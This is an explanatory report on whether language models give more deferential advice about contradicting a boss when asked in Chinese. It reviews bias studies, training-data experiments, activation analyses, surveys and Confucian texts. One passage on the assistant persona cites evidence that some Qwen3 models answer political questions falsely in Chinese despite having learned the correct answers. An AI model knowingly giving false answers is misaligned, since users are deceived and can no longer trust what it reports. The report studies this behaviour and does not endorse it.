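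It is also unclear which behaviour the correlation describes. The abstract links it to a measure of how badly the group behaves, but the hypothesis Fukui registered in advance concerns the gap between what agents say and what they do. Hofstede's power distance score for China is twice that of the United States, and Chinese and English differ in the direction the correlation would predict on the first measure (+0.28 for Chinese, −2.49 for English) but in the opposite direction on the second (+0.32 and +1.40).

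### When the boss's claim is wrong

None of these experiments includes a boss, but how readily a model contradicts people could still affect its advice about one. Suppose an employee asks whether to say anything when their manager wants to launch a product because a survey of 20 customers "proves" it will sell. A useful reply has to judge that claim first. If the English reply says that 20 customers can't prove this and the Chinese reply says that the sample size is "open to discussion", the Chinese-speaking employee has less reason to object, even if both replies recommend raising concerns.

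If the employee is mistaken, the same reluctance to contradict has the opposite effect. A model that is less likely to point out the mistake may leave the employee to raise a bad objection in a meeting, and the manager would then face more defiance. Less contradiction in Chinese could therefore lead to either more or less deference at work, depending on who is wrong.

It is also uncertain whether the indirectness in factual corrections carries over to advice, since the advice Won and Hu collected was less tentative in Chinese, Japanese and Korean than in English.

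## What could cause the shift?

A model could answer differently in Chinese because it learned different norms from Chinese text, because it guesses that the user lives in China, or because translation changes the question. Its post-training and its use of rating scales could also differ between languages. Several of these causes could operate in the same model, but each would lead to different test results.

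| Possible cause | What we should see if it is at work |
|---|---|
| Chinese and English training texts carry different norms | Models from different developers shift in the same direction, and training on more Chinese text strengthens the shift |
| The model infers where the user lives | The shift shrinks once users say where they work, and naming China in an English prompt has much the same effect as writing in Chinese |
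| Translation, honorifics or formality change the question | The shift depends on the translator and on how formal the wording is |
| Post-training or content rules differ by language | The shift varies between developers and is small or absent before post-training |
| The model uses rating scales differently in each language | Ratings of unrelated and even opposite statements move together, but choices and written advice stay the same |

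### Different norms in the training text

If Chinese writing about bosses recommends more deference than English writing does, a model could learn both patterns and reproduce the one that matches the prompt language. Nobody appears to have tested this for bosses, but researchers have tested it for politics.

*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five Chinese models, five American ones and one European one, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on seven disputes between China and the United States, such as Taiwan and tariffs. It scored answers from −2 (most favourable to China) to +2 (most favourable to the United States). All 11 models moved towards China's position when the question was in Mandarin, by 0.84 points on average and by at least 0.49. Switching to Portuguese moved them by only 0.12, so the effect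 doesn't come simply from leaving English.

Model origin mattered about as much as language. Across both languages, the Chinese models averaged −0.75 and the American ones +0.12. But the American models shifted in Mandarin too, so the rules Chinese developers follow can't be the whole explanation.

Training text is the most likely shared cause. However, the same pattern would appear if a model treated Mandarin as a sign that the user was in mainland China and adjusted its answer accordingly. Guey and colleagues did not change any model's training, and they describe their result as an association.

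Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, did change the training. Their paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. They started from Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model that had seen little Chinese, and gave it extra training on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that followed a government script
- other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates
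- a random sample of Chinese web text that excluded both kinds of news

Each version then went through standard post-training in English and answered 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's Chinese answers were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time (50% would mean no difference). The other two sets had a smaller effect in the same direction. The effect was strongest in Chinese, but it also appeared in other languages, including English.

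The differences between the three versions are causal evidence that Chinese training text can change a model's Chinese answers. The versions had different training text but the same kind of post-training and the same questions, so neither post-training nor translation can explain the differences.

It is less certain how closely the experiment resembles the training of commercial models, but their training data probably includes similar material. Waight and colleagues found text that overlapped heavily with state-scripted or state-curated news in 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Commercial models could complete between 3% and 10% of the distinctive phrases from this news.

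Human raters comparing GPT-3.5's answers about China judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes a wider test of the newer GPT-5.5 across 38 countries. The less open a country's media, the more the answers in its language favoured those in power.

The shift seems to reflect learned opinions about particular governments more than deference to whoever is in charge. When prompted in Chinese, several of the four commercial models that Waight and colleagues tested became more favourable to Russia and North Korea, but the four showed no clear shift towards the American or British government. If Chinese prompts brought out a general respect for authority, the models should have become more favourable to those governments too.

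The mechanism may also be weaker for advice about bosses. Waight and colleagues expect institutions to influence models most when they produce a lot of text, word key ideas consistently, and use a language that is scarce in the training data and mostly confined to one country. Chinese writing about bosses probably lacks the consistent wording, since it includes employees' complaints as well as etiquette advice. The survey results also don't fit well with a shared norm. All 11 models shifted in the same direction on China's politics, but on Hofstede's power distance index, three of the six models scored higher in Chinese and three scored lower.

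### A guess about where the user lives

A prompt in Chinese is a strong clue to where the user lives, and models could combine that clue with their internal information about countries. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) describes a simple classifier trained to identify which of 22 countries a cultural statement came from, using the internal activity of Google's Gemma-2-9B. It scored 53.2% on a measure that weights all countries equally, compared with 4.5% for guessing.

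The same researchers found that when a prompt didn't specify a country, 33.1% of Gemma's answers fitted the United States best and 26.9% fitted the United Kingdom. English answers may therefore not be a neutral baseline. If a model assumes an American office in English and a Chinese one in Chinese, the difference between its answers reflects both assumptions.

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) compares prompts that name a country with prompts that only use its language. It also identifies patterns of internal activity that, when added to a model's processing, make its answers more specific to a local culture. Patterns from one kind of task also worked on others. Models therefore seem to represent local context in a fairly general way, which could plausibly affect advice about the workplace as well as answers about food or holidays.

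Earlier results give this explanation mixed support. In Jeripity Venkata's study, users who named China received equally individualist advice in both languages, on average. We would expect this if the models used language as a clue and ignored it when they had better information. But GPT-4.1's power distance score stayed high in Chinese even when the model played an American.

This explanation overlaps with the one about training text, because a model's assumptions about Chinese offices also come from that text. The two explanations differ in whether the model applies those assumptions to anyone who writes in Chinese or only to people who appear to work in China.

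### Separating the question from the reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. If they reason in the user's language, a Chinese prompt changes both what they read and what they write. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, published a method in January 2026 for measuring the two effects separately:

1. They collected 847 posts from an English-language Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese dataset.
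2. They used language models to translate each story into the other language.
3. They had nine models judge whether the storyteller was in the wrong, under all four combinations of story language and reasoning language.
4. They measured how far the share of "wrong" verdicts moved when only the story's language changed, and how far it moved when only the reasoning language changed.

These are the results for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 on the Chinese dilemmas:

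| Share of storytellers judged wrong | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 45.1% | 29.1% |
| Story in Chinese | 43.6% | 31.5% |

Changing the story's language moved the share by 1.5 points in the first column and 2.4 in the second, or about 2 on average. Changing the reasoning language moved it by 16.0 points in the first row and 12.1 in the second, or about 14 on average.

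Most models were less extreme. Across all nine, Li and colleagues report an average effect of 7.2 points for reasoning language and 3.5 for story language on the Reddit posts, and 6.9 and 3.3 on the Chinese dilemmas. Averaging the percentages they print for each model gives different figures (11.3 and 7.2 on the Reddit posts, 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese dilemmas), so the exact ratio is doubtful, but reasoning language has the larger effect in both calculations.

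In a comparison of 13,017 pairs of answers to the same story, reasoning in Chinese rather than English changed 19% of verdicts, and about two thirds of those changes were in the storyteller's favour. This leniency isn't the same as deference to authority, because a model that sides more with storytellers would excuse an employee who shouted at a manager as readily as a manager who silenced an employee.

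The language of the reasoning also probably did not cause the whole effect. To get Chinese reasoning, Li and colleagues told each model that it was "a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", which also gave it a persona. When the Chinese dilemmas were presented in Chinese, ERNIE never obeyed the matching instruction to reason in English, yet that instruction still raised its share of "wrong" verdicts from 31.5% to 43.6%. The persona probably mattered more there than the language of the reasoning. Among the six models that nearly always obeyed, the effects of reasoning language and story language were closer together, at 5.2 and 3.5 points respectively.

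Li and colleagues tried to remove the persona effect by telling three models to answer in Chinese but keep the moral standards they would use in English. With this instruction, only about four more of ERNIE's verdicts matched its English ones, and about one more each for Qwen and Claude. The test used just 30 stories, too few to show how much of the effect came from the persona. The models' reasoning in Chinese also had only about a quarter as many characters as their reasoning in English. Chinese takes fewer characters to say the same thing, but the models may also have deliberated less.

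The language of the question seems to matter more for advice. When the models Won and Hu tested were asked a question in Chinese, Japanese or Korean but had to answer in English, most of the drop in confrontation remained. Both studies' results could be right, because they used different tasks and models, and Won and Hu controlled only the language of the answer, not that of any reasoning before it.

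### How much authority counts in each language

Li and colleagues also examined which moral concerns drove the verdicts. Five models scored each story on six concerns, including care, loyalty and authority, from −2 (the storyteller acts against the concern) to +2 (it is the storyteller's main principle). Li and colleagues then fitted this equation for each model and language combination:

log-odds of a "wrong" verdict = baseline + sum of (weight of each concern × its score)

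The baseline shows how harsh the model is in general. A positive weight means the model judges storytellers more harshly when they rely on that concern, and a negative weight means the model judges them more leniently.

The language of the reasoning affected the baseline more than the language of the story did. The ranking of the concerns by weight stayed much the same across languages, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. Li and colleagues conclude that the models kept the same priorities in Chinese but applied them more leniently.

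The researchers split authority into family authority, such as household rules, and institutional authority, which includes the workplace. The weight of institutional authority depended more on the language of the story than on the language of the reasoning. On the Reddit posts, it changed by 0.10 with story language and 0.05 with reasoning language. On the Chinese dilemmas, it changed by 0.13 and 0.08, respectively. These figures give only the size of the change, so they don't show whether institutional authority counted for more or less in Chinese.

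The results for family authority do include a direction. Its weight was higher in the all-Chinese version of the Reddit posts than in the all-English version for six of the nine models, and lower for three. In Chinese, those six were therefore slightly harsher towards people who relied on family authority and slightly more lenient towards people who defied it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if Chinese made models more deferential. But the changes were small, and the scores behind them are not very reliable. In a check on 40 deliberately difficult cases, the models' authority scores had a correlation of only 0.20 with those of human raters.

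### Translation, honorifics and formality

Chinese has an ordinary and a polite word for "you" (*ni* and *nin*), and employees often address a superior by surname and title. Someone translating "I told Karen she was wrong" must choose between keeping "Karen" and writing something like "Manager Wang". The title suggests a more formal office, so more cautious advice could be a sensible response to the changed situation.

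Li and colleagues told the translating models to adapt cultural details where appropriate. In one post, YouTube clips became videos on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app, and a text message became a WeChat link, which suggested that the storyteller lived in China. In another case, a homeowner had asked two relatives staying in the house not to shower together. The all-English verdict was against the homeowner, while the all-Chinese verdict supported the homeowner's right to set rules and mentioned Chinese family culture, although the original post doesn't mention China.

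To check the effect of translation, Li and colleagues translated the Reddit posts again with Google Translate. The gap between the all-English and all-Chinese verdicts shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. The reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.188), but the first translation may still have caused a good part of the gap. Reasoning language still had about twice the effect of story language, so that finding did not depend on the translator.

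Won and Hu's back-translation control makes a large change in the meaning of their advice questions unlikely. It would be much worse at detecting a change in politeness, because *ni* and the more polite *nin* both translate back as "you". Neither team varied the honorifics alone.

### Shared concepts and a different assistant

Researchers can also look for language differences inside a model. Hu and colleagues use earlier work of this kind to argue that a prompt's language doesn't activate a separate culture in the model. They cite evidence that models represent a concept with largely the same internal units in different languages, and that they reason in a shared, English-centred space before converting the result into the output language.

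A model could use the same concept of a boss in Chinese and English and still give different advice, because it could also keep track of the language, the likely country or the way an assistant should behave.

In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (November 2026), Yoo, Rozen and Harris reported that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B represents its role as an assistant differently across languages. A model's activations at each step of processing are a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Yoo and colleagues had Qwen answer 50 general questions in its normal role and averaged the activations. They then had it answer as 30 characters, including a soldier, a shaman and a teacher, and averaged those too. Subtracting the second average from the first gives an arrow that points from role-playing towards the ordinary assistant.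 They repeated this in 31 languages.

To compare two arrows **a** and **b**, they used cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (|**a**| × |**b**|)

The top part multiplies the arrows' matching numbers and adds up the results. The bottom part multiplies the arrows' lengths, and dividing by it makes the answer depend only on direction. The answer is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

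The Chinese and English arrows had a cosine similarity of 0.62, an angle of about 52 degrees. This was the lowest figure for any high-resource language, defined as one with more than 1% of the pages in a large web archive. The high-resource languages averaged 0.85, and Spanish reached 0.91. Two separate measurements in English had a similarity of 0.97, so random variation is unlikely to explain the Chinese result. A shortage of Chinese text is also an unlikely cause, particularly in a model from a Chinese company.

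Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant may have a rule-following tendency that the English one lacks. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. Yoo and colleagues cite evidence that Qwen3 models refuse some political questions in Chinese, or answer them falsely, despite having learned the correct answers. They also cite research in which training on a narrow task changed a model's wider persona. Training a model to be careful about the government could therefore, in principle, make it more careful about bosses.

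Their direct evidence for rule-following is thin. It comes from a method that finds the words an arrow makes a model more or less likely to produce. "Adherence" was among the words at the assistant end of the Chinese arrow, but so were several sexual terms. The words at the other end included "really", "funny" and "guys", so the arrow could just as well reflect formality.

The low similarity of 0.62 shows that the directions differ, but not how much the Chinese assistant's behaviour differs or whether it is more obedient. Yoo and colleagues tested whether moving activations along these directions changed Qwen's behaviour, but they measured compliance with harmful requests, not advice about superiors. They also could not inspect Qwen's training data, so they can't tell whether the difference came from the original training text or from post-training.

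Political answers show why those two sources are hard to separate. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite gave neutral answers or declined to take a side on 79.7% of Guey and colleagues' prompts about China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, but on 27.3% of those about trade. This difference looks like a developer's choice about particular topics. But a developer's country also influences which texts and languages it uses, and *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that outsiders can't easily separate these influences from moderation policies.

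### Different use of rating scales

If a model tends to choose higher numbers in Chinese, it will appear to agree more with almost any statement. Guey and colleagues guarded against this by asking each question in two opposite forms. For example, one statement was that a formal American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and the other swapped "preserve" and "undermine". A model that agreed with both got an average score of zero. All 11 models still moved towards China's position in Mandarin, so a tendency to agree more can't explain that result.

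Many of the psychological questionnaires lack this protection. Scale use probably explains part of Aksoy's results on moral foundations, for example.

Scale use is a poor explanation for GPT-4.1's jump in power distance. Hofstede's formula subtracts some answers from others, so adding the same amount to all four answers leaves the index unchanged. Scale use could affect the index only if it changed some answers more than others.

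A difference in ratings can also be part of a wider difference in style. The two models that Hu and colleagues tested were more effusive in English than in Chinese, whether or not they were using a rating scale. They rated both calm and excitement as more desirable in English. When they described their ideal state in their own words, their English answers also contained more words for excitement (1.50 per answer, compared with 0.44 in Chinese) and more words for calm (2.83, compared with 1.90).

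### What the evidence can separate for deference

The rating-scale explanation is easiest to reject for advice, because the models in Won and Hu's study chose between courses of action and still recommended confrontation less often outside English. This drop appeared in every group of languages, so it doesn't need a specifically Chinese cause. Chinese workplace norms or content rules could have added to it, but they can't explain all of it.

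Translation may still be part of the cause, particularly through small changes in formality. Post-training is harder to assess because the advice experiments tested only models that had already been post-trained. To separate its effect from that of the training text, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after post-training, or repeat Waight and colleagues' experiment with Chinese writing about workplaces.

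It is also unclear from the evidence so far whether a model has learned to give more deferential advice in Chinese or is inferring that the user works in a hierarchical office. Both would produce the same reply to an employee who writes in Chinese and asks only whether to contradict the boss. If the employee adds that the office is in Chicago and that the boss welcomes open criticism, a model that had inferred a hierarchical office should change its advice, but one that links Chinese itself with deference may still advise caution.

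## What do Chinese speakers and Chinese traditions expect when a superior is wrong?

If people in Chinese-speaking workplaces expect employees to hold back when a superior is wrong, a model that advises more caution in Chinese may be adapting correctly. But it's hard to say which expectations the model should match, because managers in China report far more hierarchy than they want, and attitudes to authority in mainland China are closer to those in the United States than to those in Taiwan.

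### How things are and how people want them to be

GLOBE's survey of middle managers, from the mid-1990s, has separate power distance scores for how things are and how they should be. Shi and Wang (2011), in *Cultural Distance between China and US across GLOBE Model and Hofstede Model*, give the scores for both countries:

| Power distance (1 to 7) | China | United States | Average of all societies |
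|---|---|---|---|
| How things are | 5.02 | 4.92 | 5.16 |
| How things should be | 3.01 | 2.88 | 2.75 |
| Difference | 2.01 | 2.04 | 2.41 |

In GLOBE's survey, Chinese managers reported slightly more hierarchy than American managers (by about a quarter of the standard deviation between societies) and also wanted slightly more (by about two fifths of one). But on Hofstede's index, the two countries are nearly two standard deviations apart. A model that treats Chinese offices as much more hierarchical than American ones would fit Hofstede's scores but not GLOBE's.

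Both indices measure more than whether employees speak up. The *Dimensions of Culture Questionnaire*, which adapts GLOBE's items, has one item on whether followers should question their leaders when they disagree or obey them without question, and another on whether power is concentrated at the top or shared throughout society. A very centralised company could still have a director who expects to hear about problems.

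On these figures, the gap between Chinese practice and Chinese aspirations is about 20 times as large as the gap between Chinese and American practice. A model that matched Chinese practice would aim for 5.02, and one that matched Chinese aspirations would aim for 3.01. Switching from Chinese to American practice would move the target by 0.10.

That ratio is only a rough guide, because some managers who rejected inequality in the abstract may still have disliked it when their own staff contradicted them. Some of the practice scores may also reflect unfounded stereotypes about a society instead of its actual features, according to a criticism that Shi and Wang cite.

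Practice and aspiration are useful for different parts of the advice. Suppose an employee in Shenzhen wants to tell a director that a launch date is unrealistic. Practice helps predict how the director will react, which the employee needs to know even if they hate the hierarchy, but it doesn't determine what they should do. If a model recommends silence because silence is common, it will give that advice to many people who would prefer a more open office, and each will take the others' silence as a sign that nobody else wants change. A model that matches aspirations avoids this, but the employee suffers if the director is less open-minded than the average survey respondent.

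GLOBE's *Confucian Asia* gives some support to both sides. It covers China, Hong Kong, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, and reports that people in these societies want much less power distance than they have, but that the level they want is still one of the two highest of any group of societies. Managers there also rated participative leadership lower than managers in most other groups did, and were slightly less critical of leaders who protect their own status and face.

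However, GLOBE interprets the region's high practice score as a sign that people accept and endorse authority. The practice score measures how things are, so it can't show that people endorse them, particularly when the same managers say they want something different. China's own practice score is also slightly below the average of all the societies.

There is some evidence that teams don't work better when supervisors match the local level of hierarchy. *Should Management Practice Adapt to Cultural Values?* (2016) compares the theory that supervisors should fit their practices to the local culture with the theory that the same practices work everywhere. It distinguishes a society's values from its workplace practices, and uses measures of collaboration, innovation and team performance. The study concludes against adapting to power distance. But its employees were in the United States and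 India, and a supervisor choosing how to run a team risks much less than a subordinate deciding whether to object.

### Greater respect for authority

The table shows how much Chinese-speaking societies differ in their answers to the World Values Survey's question on greater respect for authority in its latest wave. The figures for mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan come from Kennedy's *Contained Emancipative Social Values*, and the others from the survey itself.

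| Society | Good (%) | Don't mind (%) | Bad (%) | Good minus bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 61 | 20 | 18 | +43 |
| Australia | 57 | 30 | 11 | +46 |
| United States | 55 | 32 | 12 | +43 |
| Singapore | 39 | 45 | 15 | +24 |
| Hong Kong | 23 | 42 | 34 | −11 |
| Taiwan | 19 | 15 | 63 | −44 |

People in mainland China were a little more likely than Americans to welcome greater respect for authority, but also more likely to call it bad, so the balance of opinion was the same. The American, Australian and Singaporean figures are raw counts of respondents, not population estimates, so differences of a few points mean little. The difference between mainland China and Taiwan is far too large to dismiss for that reason.

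So if a model becomes more deferential whenever a prompt is in Chinese, it can't be matching the attitudes of Chinese speakers in general. Most Chinese speakers live in mainland China, so it's reasonable to guess at first that a user is from there, but the prompt often contains better clues. People in Taiwan and Hong Kong usually write traditional characters, while those in mainland China and Singapore usually write simplified ones. Language and society can also be only loosely connected. In Singapore, about 81% of the World Values Survey interviews were in English and 19% in Mandarin, and the sample includes Malay and South Asian residents.

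Kennedy links the differences within East Asia to political freedom, since respondents in China, the least free of these places, are the most favourable to authority. But that explanation doesn't extend to the United States and Australia, which are free but gave answers close to China's. Another possible explanation is that people in different places understand "authority" differently. Kennedy treats the question as a measure of deference to government leaders, while an American might have been thinking of parents, teachers or the police, and neither reading is about managers.

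Attitudes in mainland China have also changed a lot. The share of people who said greater respect for authority would be good was 24% in 1990, a year after the Tiananmen Square crackdown. It reached 53% in 2001, fell to 41% by 2013 and jumped to 61% in 2018. Kennedy attributes the jump to the government's messaging under Xi Jinping rather than to a revival of Confucian values.

Part of that pattern comes from people who gave no opinion. In 2007, 29% of respondents answered "don't know", compared with 12% in 2013 and 1% in 2018. Among those who gave an opinion, the share answering "good" was 64% in 2001, 61% in 2007, 47% in 2013 and 61% in 2018. Among these respondents, the recent rise is 14 points instead of 20, and it only returns the share to roughly its level in the 2000s. Still, the share changed too much within a few years to look like a fixed cultural trait.

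Ng and Shimizu (2024), in *Authoritarian Tendencies of Chinese People in Different Regions*, found similar differences among ethnic Chinese respondents alone. In mainland China, 62% said their government should have the right to monitor all emails and other online communication. The figure was 37% in Taiwan, 26% in Singapore, 24% in Malaysia and 23% in Hong Kong. In Malaysia, ethnic Chinese respondents were much less likely to agree than Malays (40%). The question is about governments, but the differences make it hard to argue that Chinese people share a general tendency to submit to authority wherever they live.

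### Speaking up in Chinese workplaces

Management researchers call it "voice" when employees raise ideas or concerns on their own initiative. In *Psychological Antecedents of Promotive and Prohibitive Voice*, Liang, Farh and Farh (2012) surveyed 239 Chinese employees twice, distinguishing suggestions for improvement from warnings about practices or mistakes that could cause harm. Employees who felt obliged to bring about constructive change were more likely to make suggestions later. The strongest predictor of warnings was psychological safety, the belief that speaking up won't bring punishment or humiliation.

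These results suggest that when an employee spots a flaw in a senior leader's plan, a good adviser would find out how that leader has treated people who raised problems before. The adviser can learn very little about that from the language the employee asks in. The study measured voice after its predictors, which makes the order of events clearer, but it can't prove that feeling safe caused employees to give warnings. Employees who are confident for other reasons may both feel safer and speak up more.

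Chinese employees also differ in how much hierarchy they accept, and these differences affect their behaviour. *Individual-Level Cultural Values as Moderators of Perceived Organizational Support–Employee Outcome Relationships in China* (Farh, Hackett and Liang, 2007) studied 163 pairs of supervisors and subordinates in mainland China. Among employees who scored low on power distance or on traditional Chinese values, attitudes and performance at work were more closely tied to how well they thought the organisation supported them. High scorers' work seemed to depend less on how the organisation treated them. Employees from both groups might send a chatbot the same question in the same language.

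*Culture and Procedural Justice* (2001), by Brockner, Ackerman and colleagues, provides better evidence of a real cultural difference. In four studies, they compared people from places with low power distance, such as the United States and Germany, with people from places with higher power distance, including mainland China and Hong Kong. Having little say in decisions harmed people's attitudes, such as their commitment to the organisation, more in places with low power distance. This suggests that an American employee may resent being ignored more than a Chinese employee would. But an employee who doesn't mind being left out of decisions may still think they should speak up about a serious mistake.

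Face gives employees a reason to object in private, but managers elsewhere dislike public criticism too. *Keeping It Between Us* (Isaakyan, Sherf and colleagues, 2021) found that managers were more likely to support ideas that employees raised privately, because a public challenge threatened the manager's image. That threat is close to what Chinese speakers mean by losing face. So if a model recommends a private conversation when prompted in Chinese but an objection in front of the whole meeting when prompted in English, its English advice could be worse.

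General attitudes to authority also vary with age and education. In Kennedy's analysis of the 2018 survey, older people in mainland China were slightly more in favour of greater respect for authority, and more educated people were less in favour. One step up the education scale made about as much difference as being 30 years younger, although the age estimate is rough. People with higher incomes were more in favour, which Kennedy suggests may reflect a middle-class desire for stability. If people who ask chatbots about their bosses are younger and better educated than average, the national figure will overstate how much they value authority.

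### The duty to object and the case for obedience

The Confucian classics include a duty to remonstrate (*jian*), which means to object on principle when a ruler or parent is doing wrong. Yet people often trace deference in Chinese workplaces to Confucianism, and Ng and Shimizu describe a common view that Confucian respect for hierarchy makes obedience a virtue.

The clearest statement is in chapter 15 of the *Classic of Filial Piety*, where Zengzi asks his teacher Confucius whether a son who obeys all his father's commands is filial. Confucius is appalled by the question and replies that an emperor with seven ministers willing to argue with him would keep his empire even if he had lost his way, and that a father with a son willing to do the same would not fall into wrongdoing. He concludes that a son or minister must oppose a father or ruler who is about to do wrong, and that obedience alone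 does not make someone filial.

Other texts apply the duty to rulers and to judgement as well as morals:

- In *Analects* 14.22, a disciple wants to know how to serve a ruler. Confucius tells him not to deceive the ruler, but to stand up to him.
- In *Analects* 13.15, Confucius warns that a ruler whose words are bad, and whom nobody opposes, comes close to ruining the state.
- In "The Way of the Son", a chapter of the *Xunzi*, the highest conduct is to follow the Way rather than one's ruler, and what is right rather than one's father. A son should disobey if obedience would endanger his parents, disgrace them or make him behave like an animal.

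In the *Xunzi* passage, disobedience in these cases is a form of loyalty. An employee could use the same reasoning to defend correcting a manager whose plan would embarrass the whole department.

The classics give more support to obedience once the superior has refused to listen. *Analects* 4.18 advises children to object to their parents gently. If the parents won't change their minds, the children should remain respectful, not go against them, and carry on without resentment. Some commentators read "not go against them" as not giving up the original purpose, which would allow the children to try again. In the *Book of Rites*, a minister whose ruler has ignored three objections should leave, but a son whose father has ignored three should follow him in tears.

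A boss is more like the ruler than the father, because an employee can resign. If the comparison holds, the employee should object, possibly more than once, and consider leaving over a serious enough matter. Someone who can't afford to lose the job might reasonably find the comparison unhelpful.

Much of the Confucian advice is also about manner. In *Analects* 16.6, Confucius lists three mistakes people make in the presence of a superior: speaking too early, staying silent when it is time to speak, and speaking without watching the superior's face. A model could use this passage to suggest a better moment or a gentler opening, but it would misuse the passage if it recommended silence, which is a mistake when it is time to speak.

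Other passages support deference. In *Analects* 1.2, the disciple Youzi says that people who are good sons and younger brothers are rarely inclined to offend (*fan*) their superiors. Confucius later uses the same verb for standing up to a ruler. In *Analects* 14.26, Confucius tells people who don't hold an office not to involve themselves in its policies. A junior employee could take this as a reason not to comment on another department's strategy.

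The strongest classical case for obedience comes from the Legalists, who wanted rulers to govern through strict laws, rewards and punishments. One of them, Han Fei, argued in the third century BCE that order depends on ministers serving rulers, sons serving fathers and wives serving husbands, and that ministers should not encroach on a ruler's position even if the ruler is unworthy. He also told of a marquis who fell asleep drunk and woke to find that the keeper of his hat had covered him with a robe. The marquis punished the keeper of the robe for neglecting his duty and the keeper of the hat for exceeding his.

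Even Han Fei wants ministers to speak up about some things. He advises rulers to hold ministers responsible for staying silent as well as for what they say, and to judge their proposals by the results. But he offers ministers little protection. In his essay on the difficulties of persuasion, he compares a ruler to a dragon that can be tamed and ridden but kills anyone who brushes against the scales under its throat. The essay is mostly about how to read a ruler's mood and motives, so it covers how to object and the risks of objecting more than whether to object.

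A model can't learn from these texts what an employee in Shanghai expects from a manager today. Like GLOBE's second score, the passages on remonstrance describe how things should be, and writers may have insisted on the duty because so few ministers dared to carry it out. Several passages also concern wrongdoing far more serious than an overoptimistic sales forecast. But the texts do undermine the argument that deferential advice in Chinese is justified because Chinese tradition recommends silence.

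### Do models only do what bilingual people do?

Several experiments suggest that bilingual people sometimes answer the same question differently in each language, so a defender of the models could say that shifting with the language is normal human behaviour.

In *Cultural Accommodation*, Ralston, Cunniff and Gustafson (1995) gave bilingual Hong Kong managers a values questionnaire in either Chinese or English. Their answers tended to move towards the values associated with the language they were using. Management researchers were already concerned about this effect. In *Empirical reminder about language effects in cross-cultural business and management research*, Schermerhorn (1990) had studied how bilingual people in Hong Kong responded to questionnaire items in the two languages.

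*Language and the Bicultural Self* (Ross, Xun and Wilson, 2002) reports a similar effect in Canada. The researchers randomly assigned Chinese-born students to describe themselves in Chinese or in English, so the two groups should not have differed much in background. Those who wrote in Chinese mentioned their group memberships more often, reported lower self-esteem and agreed more with Chinese cultural views. These results resemble the shift towards interdependence that Lu and colleagues reported for GPT-4 and ERNIE.

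Chen and Bond (2010), in *Two languages, two personalities?*, studied bilinguals' behaviour as well as their questionnaire answers. In the first study, bilingual people in Hong Kong rated their own personality and those of a typical native Chinese speaker and a typical native English speaker. The second study followed bilinguals across three sessions that included real conversations. Participants seemed more assertive, extraverted and open to new experiences in English, according to Scientific American's *Polyglots Might Have Multiple Personalities*. How they came across also depended on the ethnicity of the person they were talking to, so they were responding to their audience as well as to the language.

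*Does language affect personality perception?*, by Chen, Benet-Martínez and Ng, found that bilinguals showed more dialectical thinking (tolerating contradiction and expecting change) when they used Chinese. Those who thought more dialectically also varied more in personality and behaviour between languages.

But bilinguals sometimes move away from the culture of the language they are answering in. In *Ethnic Affirmation by Chinese Bilinguals*, Yang and Bond (1980) found that Hong Kong students answered in a more Chinese way when the questionnaire was in English. One explanation is that the English version reminded the students of their Chinese identity and made them want to assert it. Bond and Yang's follow-up in 1982 found shifts in both directions, depending on the question.

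Models also move in both directions. GPT-4.1 scored much higher on power distance in Chinese and GPT-4 much lower. This similarity does little to support the comparison between models and people, because a theory that fits a rise, a fall and no change can't be used to predict how the next model will behave. The falls also seem unlikely to have the same cause, since the students had a Chinese identity to assert and there is no obvious reason why GPT-4 would.

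A more serious problem is that none of these experiments tested what advice people give. Participants described their own values and personality, or had conversations in which others judged how they came across. Someone can be more assertive in English and still give a friend the same advice in both languages on whether to report a manager's mistake. The studies are better evidence that people change their manner with the language than that they change what they recommend.

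Chen and Bond's explanation also gives a reason to be wary of having models copy bilinguals. They suggest that using a second language brings to mind what people *believe* is typical of its speakers, and that these beliefs, which may be exaggerated, then influence behaviour. Models' portrayals could be exaggerated too. In the role-play experiment by Tang and colleagues, models portrayed Chinese people as clearly more obedient to their group's authorities than Americans, whereas GLOBE's managers reported almost the same power distance in both countries. A model that shifts as bilingual people do might therefore be reproducing a stereotype.

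Bilingual people also have information that a model lacks. A manager in Hong Kong who fills in a questionnaire differently in Chinese and English still has the same job and boss, and knows how that boss reacts to bad news. When a model reads a short question in Chinese, the language may be one of its few clues about the user's workplace and boss.

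## When is the shift legitimate adaptation, and when an artifact?

A model may give different advice about contradicting a boss when someone asks in Chinese rather than English. The change is legitimate adaptation if something true and relevant about the person's workplace caused it, and an artifact of the language if it would have happened whatever the workplace was like.

### The case for adapting

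An employee whose director sidelined the last two people who corrected him needs different advice from one whose director thanks people for finding mistakes. If a model's advice is always to object at the next meeting, someone could lose their job. Karinshak and colleagues use the term "cultural encapsulation" for the general fault of offering broad solutions that aren't adapted to individual and cultural differences. They argue that this leads to misunderstanding of people's problems, and that AI tools therefore need to adapt to their users' cultures.

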